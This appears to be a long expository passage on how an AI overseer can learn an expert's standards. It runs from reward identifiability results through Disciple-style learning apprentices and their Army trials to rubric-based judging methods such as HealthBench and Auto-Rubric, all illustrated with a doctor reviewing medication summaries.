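Comparisons of complete reviews can fail to show which steps the doctor values. Suppose one possible standard gives a reviewer 1 point for opening the medication list and 3 points for the correct verdict. Another gives the same points, but awards the point for opening the list only when the reviewer reaches a verdict, right or wrong. Both standards give the same total to every complete review, so comparing complete reviews cannot distinguish them. Comparing unfinished reviews can, because if two reviewers have not yet reached a verdict and only one has opened the list, the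 first standard scores that reviewer higher and the second scores them equally. A developer who wants to know which steps matter to the doctor therefore has to ask her about parts of a review.

Some gaps in what demonstrations reveal matter only when conditions change. Suppose the doctor often asks the records office for a missing letter, and half of these requests succeed. She may value each request at 2 points because it shows diligence, or she may value a received letter at 4 points and a failed request at nothing. Either way, a request is worth 2 points on average, so her demonstrations would be the same. In a hospital where only 10% of requests succeed, a request would be worth 2 points under the first standard and 0.4 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the chances of an action's outcomes change, a reward that fits every demonstration in the old setting can give that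 action any average value in the new one. This result depends on allowing rewards to vary with the outcome as well as the action.

Combining kinds of feedback can narrow the possibilities if each kind rules out different ones. However, Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds leave similar possibilities open when all the data come from one setting. They suggest collecting feedback in several settings. For an overseer, these might be hospitals with different records systems.

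The remaining uncertainty is harmless if every standard that fits the data leads to the same decision. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how harmful it is for a particular use. They look for the decision with the best worst-case result across all the rewards that fit the data. The larger the loss in that worst case, the less adequate the data are for that use.

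The support-and-length example shows that how much labels reveal depends on what they are used for. The doctor's original labels fit any two weights that add up to 2. Suppose neither weight is negative, and the developer wants to estimate how much the doctor prefers one summary to another. If one summary leads by 1 on both features, its score is always 2 higher, so the estimate can be exact. If it leads by 1 on support but is shorter by 1, the difference in score could be anything from −2 to 2, so the labels don't show which summary the doctor prefers. The safest estimate is 0, which could be wrong by as much as 2.

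### Separating goals from mistakes

These results all assume that the developer knows what kind of mistakes the expert makes. Suppose the doctor never opens scanned letters. She may care about the evidence in them but keep forgetting to look, or she may have decided that they aren't worth her time. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, and watching her in more hospitals wouldn't necessarily show which is true.

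Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person's behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner, which turns the person's goals into actions and includes any biases. They prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner. Without assumptions about the planner, the developer can therefore learn nothing about what the doctor wants by observing her.

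Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here, because absurd explanations of the doctor's behaviour are among the simplest:

- She has no goals and would behave this way whatever she wanted.
- She values exactly the actions she takes, so she never makes a mistake.
- She dislikes exactly the actions she takes and always does what she likes least.

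Any full explanation has to reproduce everything she does, so it can't be much shorter than a plain description of her behaviour. The absurd explanations are barely longer than that description. A sensible explanation, in which she wants accurate summaries but tends to forget scanned letters, has to specify both her goals and her lapses. It also has an opposite that is nearly as simple, in which she wants inaccurate summaries but plans so badly that she produces accurate ones.

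The argument about simplicity is only partly formal, because the length of an explanation depends on the programming language used to write it. It also doesn't show that inferring goals is hopeless in practice. People routinely recognise one another's mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about what others want and what mistakes they make. A developer has to build such assumptions into a system that infers goals.

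The reward-rational formula assumes that people make mistakes at random, and less often when the consequences are worse. A doctor who misses every scanned letter doesn't fit this pattern, so an overseer trained with the formula would probably infer that scanned letters don't matter to her. Collecting more of her reviews would only make it more confident in that inference.

The developer could show her a letter she had missed and ask whether it changes her verdict. If it does, she had probably overlooked the letter rather than dismissed it. Even this test assumes that her verdict after reading the letter is closer to what she wants than her earlier one. She could also explain why she hadn't opened it, but the formula can use little of her explanation.

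## How learning apprentices build rules with an expert

A doctor's explanation of why she left a scanned letter unopened could easily become a condition in a rule, but it is hard to use in a formula about random mistakes. Many AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s, known as expert systems, consisted largely of if-then rules. A specialist called a knowledge engineer interviewed an expert, wrote down the rules she seemed to follow, tried them on cases and asked her about the failures.

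Writing the rules was slow because the expert couldn't put their knowledge in a form that a program could use, so a knowledge engineer who didn't know the subject had to do it. Researchers called this the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

Tom Mitchell, Sridhar Mahadevan and Louis Steinberg proposed a way around it in 1985. They defined a learning apprentice as an interactive program that advises its users and learns by observing and analysing the steps they contribute during normal use. The program builds rules from the steps an expert takes in her ordinary work.

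### Learning a rule from one circuit

The program LEAP helped engineers design digital circuits. It suggested ways to build each part of a circuit from simpler parts. The engineer could accept a suggestion or draw her own design, which then became a training example for LEAP.

Suppose one part of a circuit must output 1 when at least one of the signals *a* and *b* is 1 and at least one of *c* and *d* is 1. The engineer draws three NOR gates, each of which outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 0. The first gate takes *a* and *b*, the second takes *c* and *d*, and the third takes their outputs.

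LEAP has a domain theory, which here means a set of statements about what each gate does and how logical expressions can be rewritten. It uses the theory to prove that the engineer's design works:

1. The third gate outputs 1 only when the first two both output 0.
2. The first gate outputs 0 exactly when *a* or *b* is 1.
3. The second gate outputs 0 exactly when *c* or *d* is 1.
4. So the circuit outputs 1 exactly when it should.

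The program then goes back through the proof and keeps only the facts that the proof depends on. If *a* came from a keyboard and *d* from a timer, for example, it would drop those facts because no step used them. The proof would work with any four expressions in place of the four signals, so LEAP stores the general rule that three NOR gates in this arrangement can implement any function of the form (W or X) and (Y or Z).

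This method, called explanation-based generalisation, can get a general rule from one example because the proof separates the relevant facts from the rest. If 20 yes-or-no facts describe the example and any combination of them might be the rule's condition, a learner with no theory has to choose among about a million rules that fit it.

The proof shows why the circuit works, but the engineer may have chosen it for another reason. She may have wanted NOR gates because they were cheap to make, or because she had used the same arrangement the week before. LEAP would store the same rule in either case. Unless the theory also covers cost and taste, the program learns that a design is permissible but not when an expert would prefer it.

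### What happens without a good theory

A hospital could try the same method on summary A, which contains a metoprolol dose that is not in the patient's record. Suppose the theory contains these statements: a clinician may prescribe any dose in a summary, a dose with no source in the record may be wrong, and a summary is unacceptable if it may lead to a wrong prescription.

The proof that summary A is unacceptable uses the facts that "50 mg twice daily" is a dose and that this dose has no source. It doesn't use the drug's name, the size of the dose or the length of the summary. The program can therefore learn from this one case to reject any summary with an unsupported dose, without also learning to penalise numbers or length, which an overseer trained on preference labels might do.

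But the theory already implied that rule before the doctor saw the case, and her verdict only drew attention to it as worth writing down. If the theory has no statement about inferring diseases from drugs, the program can't prove that she was right to accept a summary that infers diabetes from a list of diabetes drugs, so it learns nothing. If the theory also requires a source for every claim, the program will prove her wrong.

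Mitchell, Richard Keller and Smadar Kedar-Cabelli discussed these problems in 1986. A theory may be incomplete, it may contradict itself, or its proofs may take too long to find. The theory of logic gates is largely complete and consistent, but medicine has no comparable theory from which a program could prove every verdict a good doctor would give. If it did, hospitals would have little need for the doctor's verdicts.

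### Putting the expert's answer in place of the proof

Yves Kodratoff and Gheorghe Tecuci designed Disciple for fields with weak theories and described the first version in 1987. An early application planned the manufacture of loudspeakers. Disciple suggests possible explanations and the expert identifies which are correct, whereas LEAP would look for a proof.

A Disciple agent has an ontology and a set of rules. The ontology is a hierarchy of concepts, together with the relations that can hold between them. A hospital's ontology might list metoprolol under heart medicines, heart medicines under medicines, and medicines under treatments. A relation called "source" might connect a statement in a summary to an entry in the record. The rules break a task into simpler tasks. Each step has a question, an answer and the new task that follows from the answer.

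In *User-Agent Interactions in Mixed-Initiative Learning*, Marcu, Boicu and Tecuci illustrate these explanations with an agent that planned ways around damaged bridges. An expert wanted a military unit to cross a river on a fixed military bridge. He explained in ordinary English that the bridge had a high enough load rating and that the gap was only 12 metres wide. The agent couldn't understand this sentence, but it searched its ontology for facts connecting the unit, the bridge and the river. It found that the unit's heaviest wheeled vehicle weighed 20 tons, its heaviest tracked vehicle weighed 40 tons, and the bridge could carry 70 tons. It also found that the gap was narrower than the bridge's maximum span.

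The expert could recognise these facts as what he had meant, but he couldn't have written them in the agent's formal language, because he would have needed to know the names of perhaps thousands of concepts. After he selected them, the agent kept the comparison between the vehicles and the bridge as a condition of the rule, whereas without his selection it might have kept the number 20.

### One rule from first case to exception

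Suppose the hospital builds a Disciple agent to review summaries. The doctor starts with summary A. She asks, "Does any treatment detail lack a source?" and answers, "Yes, the metoprolol dose isn't in the record." She therefore rejects the summary.

The agent searches for facts that might explain this step and lists them in order of plausibility:

- The detail gives an amount of a treatment.
- No entry in the record matches that amount.
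- Metoprolol is a heart medicine.
- Summary A is longer than average.

The doctor selects the first two. If neither had been on the list, she could have given a hint by pointing to the metoprolol entry in the medication list, and the agent would have searched again from there. (Whether the facts she selects are the ones that changed her mind is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

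Her selection settles which facts belong in the rule, but not how widely the rule applies. The agent therefore stores two conditions, a cautious one that covers little more than the case it has seen and a broad one that generalizes as far up the ontology as her explanation allows. The pair is called a plausible version space, and the right condition probably lies between the two.

The agent then looks for cases that fit the broad condition but not the cautious one. It may find them among new summaries or construct them by analogy with the first case. It proposes a verdict for each one, and the doctor agrees or disagrees.

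| Detail with no matching entry | Doctor's response to "reject" | Cautious condition covers | Broad condition covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metoprolol dose | Her own verdict | Metoprolol | Any treatment |
| Dose of apixaban, a blood thinner | Agrees | Heart and circulation medicines | Any treatment |
| Dose of amoxicillin, an antibiotic | Agrees | Any medicine | Any treatment |
| Number of physiotherapy sessions | Disagrees | Any medicine | Any medicine |

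When the expert agrees, the agent widens the cautious condition just enough to include the new case. She disagrees about physiotherapy, because a wrong number of sessions is a nuisance but wouldn't make her reject a summary, so the agent narrows the broad condition. After four cases the two conditions are the same. Real rules usually have several parts that can each be wider or narrower, so they take longer to settle, and some never settle.

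In the next disagreement, a summary gives a patient's paracetamol as 3 g a day, while the record has 1 g three times a day. No entry matches, so the agent proposes to reject the summary, and the doctor disagrees. Excluding paracetamol from the rule would be the wrong lesson, even though it would fit her answer, so the agent asks why its proposal failed and offers possible reasons. She selects "the amount follows from an entry for the same medicine". The agent adds this as an except-when condition, which blocks the rule whenever it holds. Like the rule, the condition has cautious and broad versions.

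Then a summary gives an antibiotic dose for a patient whose record contains only "antibiotics per surgical protocol". The doctor accepts the summary because the hospital's protocol fixes the dose. But the ontology has no concept of a protocol, so the agent can't offer a correct explanation, and the doctor can't point to anything in the ontology that would help. The agent can only record this summary by name as an exception.

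Such an exception is useful because it reveals a gap in the ontology. *Mixed-initiative Control for Teaching and Learning in Disciple* assigns such gaps to a separate component, the Exception-based Ontology Learning agent. At the hospital, the doctor or a knowledge engineer would add protocols to the ontology, along with a relation for the doses they specify. The agent could then replace the named exception with a condition that covers other patients treated under a protocol.

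Control passes back and forth throughout, which is why researchers call the approach mixed-initiative learning.

| Step | Who leads | What the other contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the first case | Doctor | The agent starts searching for explanations before she has finished |
| Finding explanations | Agent | She selects from the list or gives a hint |
| Writing the rule | Agent | Nothing |
| Proposing verdicts on new cases | Agent | She agrees or disagrees |
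| Explaining a failure | Agent asks | She selects a reason |
| Adding a missing concept | Doctor or knowledge engineer | The agent supplies the exceptions that reveal the gap |

The division of work follows what each side can do easily. Marcu and colleagues point out that the expert can read a formal expression fairly easily but can't compose one, while the agent can compose formal expressions but understands very little English. The doctor therefore makes many choices but writes very few formal expressions.

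Choosing from a list also solves one problem with demonstrations and corrections, where the developer has to guess what else the expert might have done. The hospital can record the alternatives shown on the screen. But a doctor in a hurry may select the first acceptable explanation, much as she may stay too close to a draft she is editing.

### Knowing which verdicts are untested

The hospital can also use the two conditions to judge how far to trust each verdict. In *Disciple-COA*, Boicu, Tecuci and colleagues distinguish four situations. A routine solution satisfies a rule's cautious condition and is very likely correct. An innovative solution satisfies only the broad condition, so it may or may not be correct. An inventive solution adapts several rules to fit a new case. In a creative situation, no rule applies and the expert has to supply the step herself.

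A hospital could let the overseer handle routine rejections alone and send the innovative ones to the doctor. After the second row of the table, for instance, an unsupported amoxicillin dose would go to her, because the agent had only seen heart and circulation medicines. A standard reward model would score the amoxicillin summary without indicating whether its training labels covered such a case. However, both bounds are approximations and a routine verdict can be wrong, so the doctor would still need to check some routine verdicts.

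### When the agent's words and its condition differ

A Disciple agent can justify its verdicts in fluent English by reusing the sentence that the expert wrote for the first case, with variables in place of the names. It doesn't understand the sentence or compose it from its formal conditions. The agent reaches its verdict by applying the formal condition, which the sentence may not match.

One rule that Boicu and colleagues print in full has this weakness. Disciple-COA criticised military plans, known as courses of action, against principles such as security. One plan assigned nobody to destroy an enemy unit that was watching for the movement of friendly forces. The expert asked whether the enemy unit was destroyed, and the answer was that it was not countered. From this, Disciple-COA learned a rule that reports a serious weakness in security.

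The rule's main condition requires only a military unit that is gathering intelligence. It does not test whether anyone countered the unit, and the explanation attached to it concerns the importance of the weakness, which is always "high". On its own, this condition would let the rule describe a unit as "is not countered" even if the plan destroyed it. An except-when condition prevents this by blocking the rule if some action in the plan destroys the unit. The paper labels this second condition a "failure explanation", which suggests that the rule had been wrongly applied to such a plan and the expert had explained why.

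So for a time the agent probably wasn't acting on the reason it stated, even though that reason was the expert's own sentence. The repaired rule is closer to that sentence but still doesn't quite match it. A plan that blinds the enemy unit with smoke arguably counters it, but the exception covers only plans that destroy the unit.

Anyone who reads the rule can see this and object. An officer who thinks smoke is enough can point to the exact condition that should change. If the overseer used a neural reward model instead, its developers would have to find the same gap by testing the model on many plans, and they would have no single line to correct.

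### How well Disciple-COA judged military plans

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested Disciple-COA in July 1999 against plan critiquers built by three other groups. Each plan consisted of a map and a statement in restricted English. The critiquers had to identify the plan's strengths and weaknesses, justify them and suggest improvements. A team of experts scored each answer, giving 50% of the marks for correctness, 30% for justification, and 10% each for being intelligible to a lay reader and for citing appropriate sources. Suggesting a remedy could earn an extra 10%.

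| Critiquer | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Disciple-COA | 114.69% | 81.99% |
| ISI-Loom | 70.20% | 57.48% |
| ISI-Expect | 63.71% | 76.01% |
| Teknowledge and Cycorp | 56.81% | 62.61% |

Recall is the critiquer's total score divided by the number of model answers the evaluators had written. It can exceed 100% because of the extra credit and because correct critiques the evaluators hadn't thought of also earned marks. Perfect marks on every model answer, including extra credit, would give at most 110%, so at least some of Disciple-COA's score came from critiques that weren't among the model answers.

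The meaning of the precision figure is less clear. Boicu and colleagues define it as the same score divided by the number of correct answers, counting both the model answers and the critiquer's new ones. By that definition precision could never be higher than recall, but two of the rivals have higher precision than recall. The evaluators may instead have divided by the number of answers each critiquer gave, which is closer to the usual definition. In that case Disciple-COA gave about 1.4 answers for every model answer, and its answers earned 82% of the basic marks on average.

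The comparison between the groups is also rough, because each had built its critiquer for a different part of the overall problem. On the later, unfamiliar plans, the teams submitted their first responses, saw the model answers, and then had a limited time to repair their systems and respond again. The paper counts how many model answers Disciple-COA matched after these repairs, so the matches partly reflect how quickly the team could teach the agent answers they had just seen. The extra critiques are better evidence, because the evaluators hadn't supplied them.

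The agent did learn quickly. Over eight days its knowledge base grew by 46%, measured in simple logical statements, and ended with 342 rules. Boicu and colleagues take the extra critiques as evidence that a very knowledgeable expert can pass on much of their expertise. But the people using Disciple to compete had also built it, and most hospitals would have no such team.

### Officers who taught the agent themselves

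A month later the researchers took Disciple-COA to an Army laboratory at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, to find out whether officers who weren't knowledge engineers could teach it. Four officers had three days of training, then each had one day to teach his own copy of the agent, with a knowledge engineer on hand in case he got stuck.

The researchers had deleted the agent's rules and tasks but left its whole ontology of objects and features. On average, each officer spent 101 minutes teaching the agent to apply the principle of the offensive and 72 minutes on the principle of security. The agent learned 26 rules in that time, about one every seven minutes, and the officers needed little or no help. At the end, it correctly identified 17 strengths and weaknesses in three plans.

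These were the same three plans the officers had used for teaching. Before the session, the researchers had also gone through the analysis of these plans with them and given them worked steps to follow. The experiment shows that an officer can enter a prepared line of reasoning into Disciple and get working rules out. It doesn't show that the rules would work on a fourth plan, or that the officers could have broken their own judgement into steps without the preparation, which may be the hardest part for many experts.

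The hospital could run a better test by having each doctor choose her own cases and then trying the agent on summaries from a different ward.

*Collaborative Assistant for Rapid Knowledge Formation and Reasoning* (Tecuci, 2004) describes a longer trial of Disciple at the US Army War College, where it had been part of two courses since 2001. The subject was centre-of-gravity analysis, which is used to identify the main source of a side's strength in a war. If the candidate is a political leader, for example, the analyst checks whether the leader is protected, well informed, influential, hard to replace and so on. The analyst rules out any candidate that lacks a necessary capability.

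In the first course, the agent learned from the instructor how to analyse a war, and the students used it as an assistant for their own cases. In the second, the students taught their own agents. The college kept Disciple in its regular syllabus, which suggests that senior officers could work with it, but classroom use does not show how often its rules were right.

In the War College project, several experts also taught separate copies of the agent, and a knowledge engineer then merged the results. This allows a way of handling disagreement that pooled preference labels don't. Suppose one psychiatrist's rule rejects any reply about self-harm that omits a crisis line, and another's makes an exception when the line has already appeared in the conversation. The person merging the rules can see exactly where they differ and ask both psychiatrists about it.

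In *Evaluating Expert-authored Rules for Military Reasoning*, Pool, Murray and colleagues describe a large experiment with experts who had no training in logic. Because expert-written rules can produce good verdicts without being good rules, they judged the rule bases separately on how well they critiqued military plans and how well they represented the knowledge. They found strengths and weaknesses in the tools available at the time, and describe getting complex logical rules directly from such experts as challenging.

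A rule can do well by the first measure and badly by the second. If every metoprolol dose in a test set happened to be invented, the rule "Reject any summary with a metoprolol dose" would give the right verdict on summary A and every other summary in the set, but a reader would see the mistake at once.

### Editing rules alongside a learning algorithm

Geoffrey Webb's Knowledge Factory, developed in the 1990s, involved the expert more directly in writing the rules. It worked with cases described by a fixed list of attributes, such as the type of statement and whether it had a source. A learning algorithm could suggest rules from these cases, and the expert could edit them or write her own. The algorithm could then refine the edited set.

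The expert and the program communicated largely through cases. If the doctor thought a rule was wrong, she could look at which past summaries it classified correctly and which it didn't. She might find that the rule was better than she had thought, or notice that the records contained no case of the kind she was worried about and add one. This is useful when a rule looks strange but fits the data, since the expert and the data can each be wrong.

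In 1999, Webb, Jason Wells and Zijian Zheng reported an experiment in which people built rule sets with and without the learning algorithm. With the algorithm, participants produced more accurate rules in less time and found the work less difficult.

The expert has to do more work at the start with Disciple, because she has to explain her first case, but Disciple can then form a rule from that case alone. The Knowledge Factory needs a collection of classified cases. Nobody has to build a large ontology for it, but somebody still has to choose the attributes, and a rule can't include protocols if no attribute records them.

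### The cost of the ontology

Most of the work in Disciple-COA took place before any officer began teaching it, and the rate of one rule every seven minutes at Fort Leavenworth doesn't include that work. The final system's ontology had 801 concepts and 444 features of objects and tasks. Tecuci, Boicu and colleagues (2001) explain in *An Innovative Application from the DARPA Knowledge Bases Programs* that the developers imported much of it from Cyc, a very large collection of general knowledge that people had encoded over many years. The developers then had to extend what they had imported.

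Describing each case also took a lot of work. Disciple-COA worked only from formal representations, which software from other groups in the DARPA programme produced from descriptions of the plans. A single plan came to about 1,500 facts. If the software had left out the enemy unit watching for movement, no rule about security could have corrected the omission.

As with formulas fitted to an expert's scores, finding the facts is harder than applying the rule. To check the dose in summary A, for example, a program would have to recognise that "metoprolol fifty bd" in the nursing notes is the same dose ("bd" means twice a day). A learning apprentice of the 1990s could do almost none of this kind of matching.

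The ontology also limits what the expert can teach, a limit that preference labels don't have. Suppose the doctor rejects a summary because it is misleading as a whole, although every statement in it has a source. The agent can only offer explanations about individual statements, and the doctor may accept one that is nearly right, which produces a readable but wrong rule. An exception can show that a concept is missing, but only if she rejects the explanations offered.

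### What language models change

Language models remove some of these difficulties. A model can read the record and look for the source of a dose, so nobody has to encode the patient's history as 1,500 facts first. It can also suggest explanations that no ontology contains. Given summary A and the doctor's verdict, it might propose "the dose has no source", "the summary is too confident" and "the reader can't tell which statements are inferred".

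Gao and colleagues' system automated this one step of the cycle by having a language model describe the preference behind each edit. But its descriptions were often inaccurate, and it didn't ask the user to choose among several. A learning apprentice would have shown her several candidates and let her select one, which would have taken a few seconds per edit.

The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* describes COA-GPT, a newer experimental system intended to cut military planning from hours or days to seconds. COA-GPT helps produce courses of action, whereas Disciple-COA criticised them. If officers receive plans at that speed, they will have much less time to examine each one, so a critic that applies their own rules would be more useful than it was in 1999.

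A hospital could combine the two approaches. A language model would propose explanations for the doctor's first verdict, and she would select or rewrite one. The model would then write a cautious and a broad version of the rule in English and search old summaries for cases where the two versions give different verdicts. She would judge those cases, and the model would revise the rule after each answer. If she made an exception that neither version could express, the model could add the words "unless a protocol fixes the dose" without a knowledge engineer or a change to an ontology.

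If the hospital wrote the rule in English, the rule would no longer have a fixed meaning. In Disciple, a dose either has a "source" relation to an entry in the record or it doesn't, and the program applies the condition the same way every time. With an English rule, the overseer has to decide what counts as a source. It might accept "usual heart tablets continued" as the source of a 50 mg dose in one summary and reject it in the next, and the rule's wording wouldn't show which reading the overseer had used. Developers who now give their overseers written criteria, usually rubrics, have accepted this trade-off.

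## Written criteria from experts and from preference labels

A rubric leaves the overseer to interpret each criterion, but it breaks one large judgement into small ones that a person can check. If an overseer rejects a summary because a dose doesn't match the patient's record, a doctor can look up the dose and disagree.

The doctor can write the criteria herself, or a language model can infer them from her preference labels. Both methods produce a list in plain English, and the two lists may look much alike, but the inferred list contains the model's guess at her reasons rather than the reasons she stated.

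### From criteria to a score

Each criterion has a weight. A judge, usually a language model, reads the output and answers yes or no for each criterion. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, turn the answers into a score like this:

score = (total weight of the criteria marked "yes") / (total of all the positive weights)

A criterion that describes a fault, such as "lists an allergy that is not in the record", can have a negative weight, so a "yes" lowers the score. Suppose the doctor gives weights to the three criteria in her original rubric.

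| Criterion | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every dose matches a dose in the record | 5 | No | Yes |
| The summary notes any missing dose | 2 | No | Yes |
| Every current medicine appears | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Score | | 0.3 | 1.0 |

A weighted sum lets many small merits outweigh one serious fault. If the doctor added eight style criteria worth 1 point each, a smooth summary with an invented dose could earn 11 points and beat a clumsy but accurate one with 10. According to Kong and colleagues, Netflix avoids this by never showing viewers an explanation that fails any "must-have" criterion, however well it does on style.

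### What a preference leaves out

If only the first and third criteria are used, with weights of 5 and 3, a summary earns 8 points if it meets both, 5 if only its doses are right, 3 if only its list of medicines is complete, and 0 if it meets neither. Once a judge has decided whether each summary meets each criterion, the summary with more points wins, and equal scores are a tie.

A developer can't work backwards from the label to the answers. Two yes-or-no answers for each of two summaries make 16 combinations, and B wins in six of them. In one of the six, both summaries have the right doses, and in another, both contain an invented dose. B wins in both cases because only A leaves out a medicine. So the label "B over A" doesn't establish that B's doses are right, even when the developer already knows the criteria and their weights. With ten criteria there would be about a million combinations.

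Two judges can disagree about individual criteria and still choose the same winner. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked GPT-4o's grading of 100 outputs by hand. GPT-4o's decisions matched the human judgments on 90.9% of individual criteria, weighted by importance, and the preferences implied by those decisions matched 96.0% of the time. Most disagreements were about softer qualities such as completeness and clarity. The researchers deliberately included very good and very poor outputs, which probably made many of the preferences easy to judge.

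In the same paper, models of different sizes judged science answers against identical criteria. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with GPT-4o, the written verdicts of a model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.61, and those of a model with 1.7 billion scored 0.44. A simple classifier applied to the smaller model's internal activations scored 0.84. The classifier had the advantage of being trained on GPT-4o's verdicts, but the small model evidently contained a lot of information about the criteria that didn't appear in its written verdicts.

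### Criteria that experts write

The medical benchmark HealthBench is the largest well-known example of expert-written rubrics. OpenAI recruited 262 physicians, who wrote 48,562 different criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and most apply to a single conversation, so a physician can be very specific about what a good answer to one patient would contain. Writing criteria for every summary would take a hospital's doctor longer than reviewing the summaries, so she would have to write general ones.

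Some evidence suggests that criteria written by people contain something that criteria written by a model lack. Rezaei and colleagues trained a small language model on rubrics written by people, which averaged 10 criteria for everyday questions and 18 for expert science questions. They trained another copy on rubrics that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote for the same questions. The copy trained on people's rubrics did better on seven of nine measures, but it had an advantage on some of them because they used rubrics by the same kind of writers. It did slightly worse on GPQA, an independent test of graduate-level science (36.2% against 36.6%).

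### Asking experts about contested cases

Experts rarely write good general criteria on the first attempt. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared ways to improve a first draft. Two experienced mathematics teachers had written a codebook, a guide for sorting what tutors say to students into 29 types of teaching move. A codebook defines categories rather than quality, but a language model applies it much as it would a rubric.

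Six language models from different companies first used the draft codebook to label 6,595 remarks by tutors. The researchers then looked for remarks on which the models disagreed, expecting these to reveal gaps in the codebook. They measured disagreement by the entropy of the six labels, scaled so that 0 means all six models agree, 0.39 means they split three to three, and 1 means they all give different labels.

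The two experts then gave feedback in three ways:

- Editing. A language model rewrote the codebook in response to the disagreements, and the experts accepted, rejected or edited its changes.
- Answering questions. A language model wrote six questions about each category, such as what to exclude and how to tell it from a similar one. The experts answered without seeing the remarks behind the questions.
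- Labelling and explaining. Each expert labelled 60 contested remarks and wrote a rationale for every label, without seeing what the models had chosen.

A language model used the answers, or the labels and rationales, to rewrite the codebook. The six models then applied each version of the codebook to 4,032 remarks that the experts had already labelled. Where the researchers tried several variants of a method, the table gives the best one.

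| Codebook | Time per expert | Agreement with the experts' labels |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | | 53.4% |
| Rewritten by a language model alone | None | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the rewrite | 53 minutes | 53.7% |
| Experts answered questions | 179 minutes | 60.5% |
| Experts labelled and explained cases | 169 minutes | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version | Six months of weekly work | 57.8% |

Editing brought almost no improvement. The model that proposed the changes had no information about which side of a boundary the experts favoured, so its choices were guesses, and an expert reading a plausible paragraph may not notice a wrong one. Having experts judge cases worked better than having them answer general questions for about the same amount of time. This fits the idea that experts can apply knowledge to a specific case that they can't state as a rule.

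The comparison in the table has three important limitations. The experts had each spent about 300 hours on the project before giving this feedback, so three hours from a newcomer would probably achieve less. They also always did the editing first and the labelling last. Finally, the codebook produced from labelling and explaining beat the experts' own final codebook, but some of its lead may come from phrasing that models follow more easily, because a language model wrote it for other language models, while the experts wrote theirs for people.

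He and colleagues also didn't test the labels without the rationales, so nobody can say how much the explanations added.

### Tuning a rubric on rationales

Kong and colleagues did make that comparison at Netflix. Their procedure adjusts the wording of the overseer's rubric and leaves the overseer itself unchanged:

1. The overseer applies the current rubric to recommendation explanations that people have marked "pass" or "fail", and gives a reason for each verdict.
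2. Wherever the overseer and the person both chose "fail", a second model compares the overseer's reason with the person's rationale.
3. A third model rewrites the rubric. It works from the cases where the verdicts differed and from those where the verdicts matched but the reasons didn't.
4. The system repeats these steps and keeps the rubric that does best on separate examples. Catching bad explanations counts three times as much as passing good ones or giving the right reason.

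A training procedure that checks only verdicts finds no error to correct when an overseer reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason.

The researchers had about 900 labelled explanations, 54% of them failures. For each of three criteria, they ran the procedure eight times with different splits of the data and compared it with an otherwise identical version that used only the verdicts. On one criterion, the rationales helped the overseer catch more bad explanations, though it also rejected more good ones. On another, the original rubric was already nearly as good as it could be, and the two versions did equally well. On the third, the version with rationales improved the rubric. Rewriting from verdicts alone made it worse in every round, so that version kept roughly the original.

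This is stronger evidence that rationales help than the codebook study provides, because only the rationales differed. But it covers just three criteria for one-sentence film and television recommendations. Netflix keeps the criteria confidential, so outsiders can't read the tuned rubrics to judge whether they express what the raters meant.

### Inferring criteria from preference labels

Many developers have preference labels but no rationales. A language model can read the labelled pairs and propose criteria that would explain them. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, do this with a method called Auto-Rubric, which proposes criteria, checks them and condenses them:

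1. Propose. A language model reads a question, the preferred answer and the rejected answer, and writes criteria that would explain the preference.
2. Check. A judge compares the two answers using only those criteria. If it chooses the wrong answer, the language model revises the criteria and the judge tries again, up to ten times.
3. Condense. After every ten pairs, the system adds the new criteria to those it has kept so far and selects a varied subset.
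4. Stop. When further pairs add nothing new, a language model arranges the remaining criteria under a few broad headings.

For the third step, the system turns each criterion into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then calculates the set's coding rate, which is high when the vectors point in different directions:

coding rate = ½ log det(*I* + *E*ᵀ*E* / (ε²*n*))

Here *E* contains the vectors, *n* is the number of criteria, *I* is the identity matrix and ε is a tolerance, which the researchers set to 0.5. Suppose each vector has length 1. A single criterion, "doses match the record", gives a rate of 0.80. A second criterion with the same meaning leaves the rate at 0.80, so the system wouldn't keep it. Adding an unrelated one instead, such as "every current medicine appears", raises the rate to 1.10.

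The process stopped after only 70 labelled pairs and produced about 60 criteria under five headings. With this rubric, the language model Qwen3-8B scored 80.9% on RewardBench 2, up from 74.4% without it. A reward model based on Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million labelled pairs scored 78.2%, though another trained reward model of similar size scored 86.5%.

### How much the labels contribute

A likely explanation for this efficiency is that the rubric contains little information from the labels. Three of Xie and colleagues' results for Auto-Rubric suggest this.

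- An existing set of general judging instructions, which used none of the 70 labels, took Qwen3-8B to 78.9% on the same test. With the larger Qwen3-32B, those instructions slightly outscored the inferred rubric there, although the rubric did better on average across four tests.
- Rewriting the criteria without checking them against the labels gave Qwen3-32B 82.0% on RewardBench 2, against 82.3% with the check. The check helped more on another test, RM-Bench (85.8% against 88.1%).
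- Rubrics inferred from people's labels and from another AI model's labels worked almost equally well, with averages of 84.6% and 84.4% for Qwen3-8B.

The results may mean that people and AI models prefer the same things. They also fit a second explanation, that the labels mostly prompt the language model to write down standards it already had. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which extends the method to images, adopts the second explanation. It describes its rubrics as putting a model's existing knowledge of preferences into words, and calls the check against labels a "weak safeguard" against the model's own biases.

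For the hospital, this would mean that 70 of the doctor's labels produce a rubric of a language model's own criteria for a good summary. The rubric might be sensible and still omit what is distinctive about her judgement, such as which gaps she thinks a reader can safely fill.

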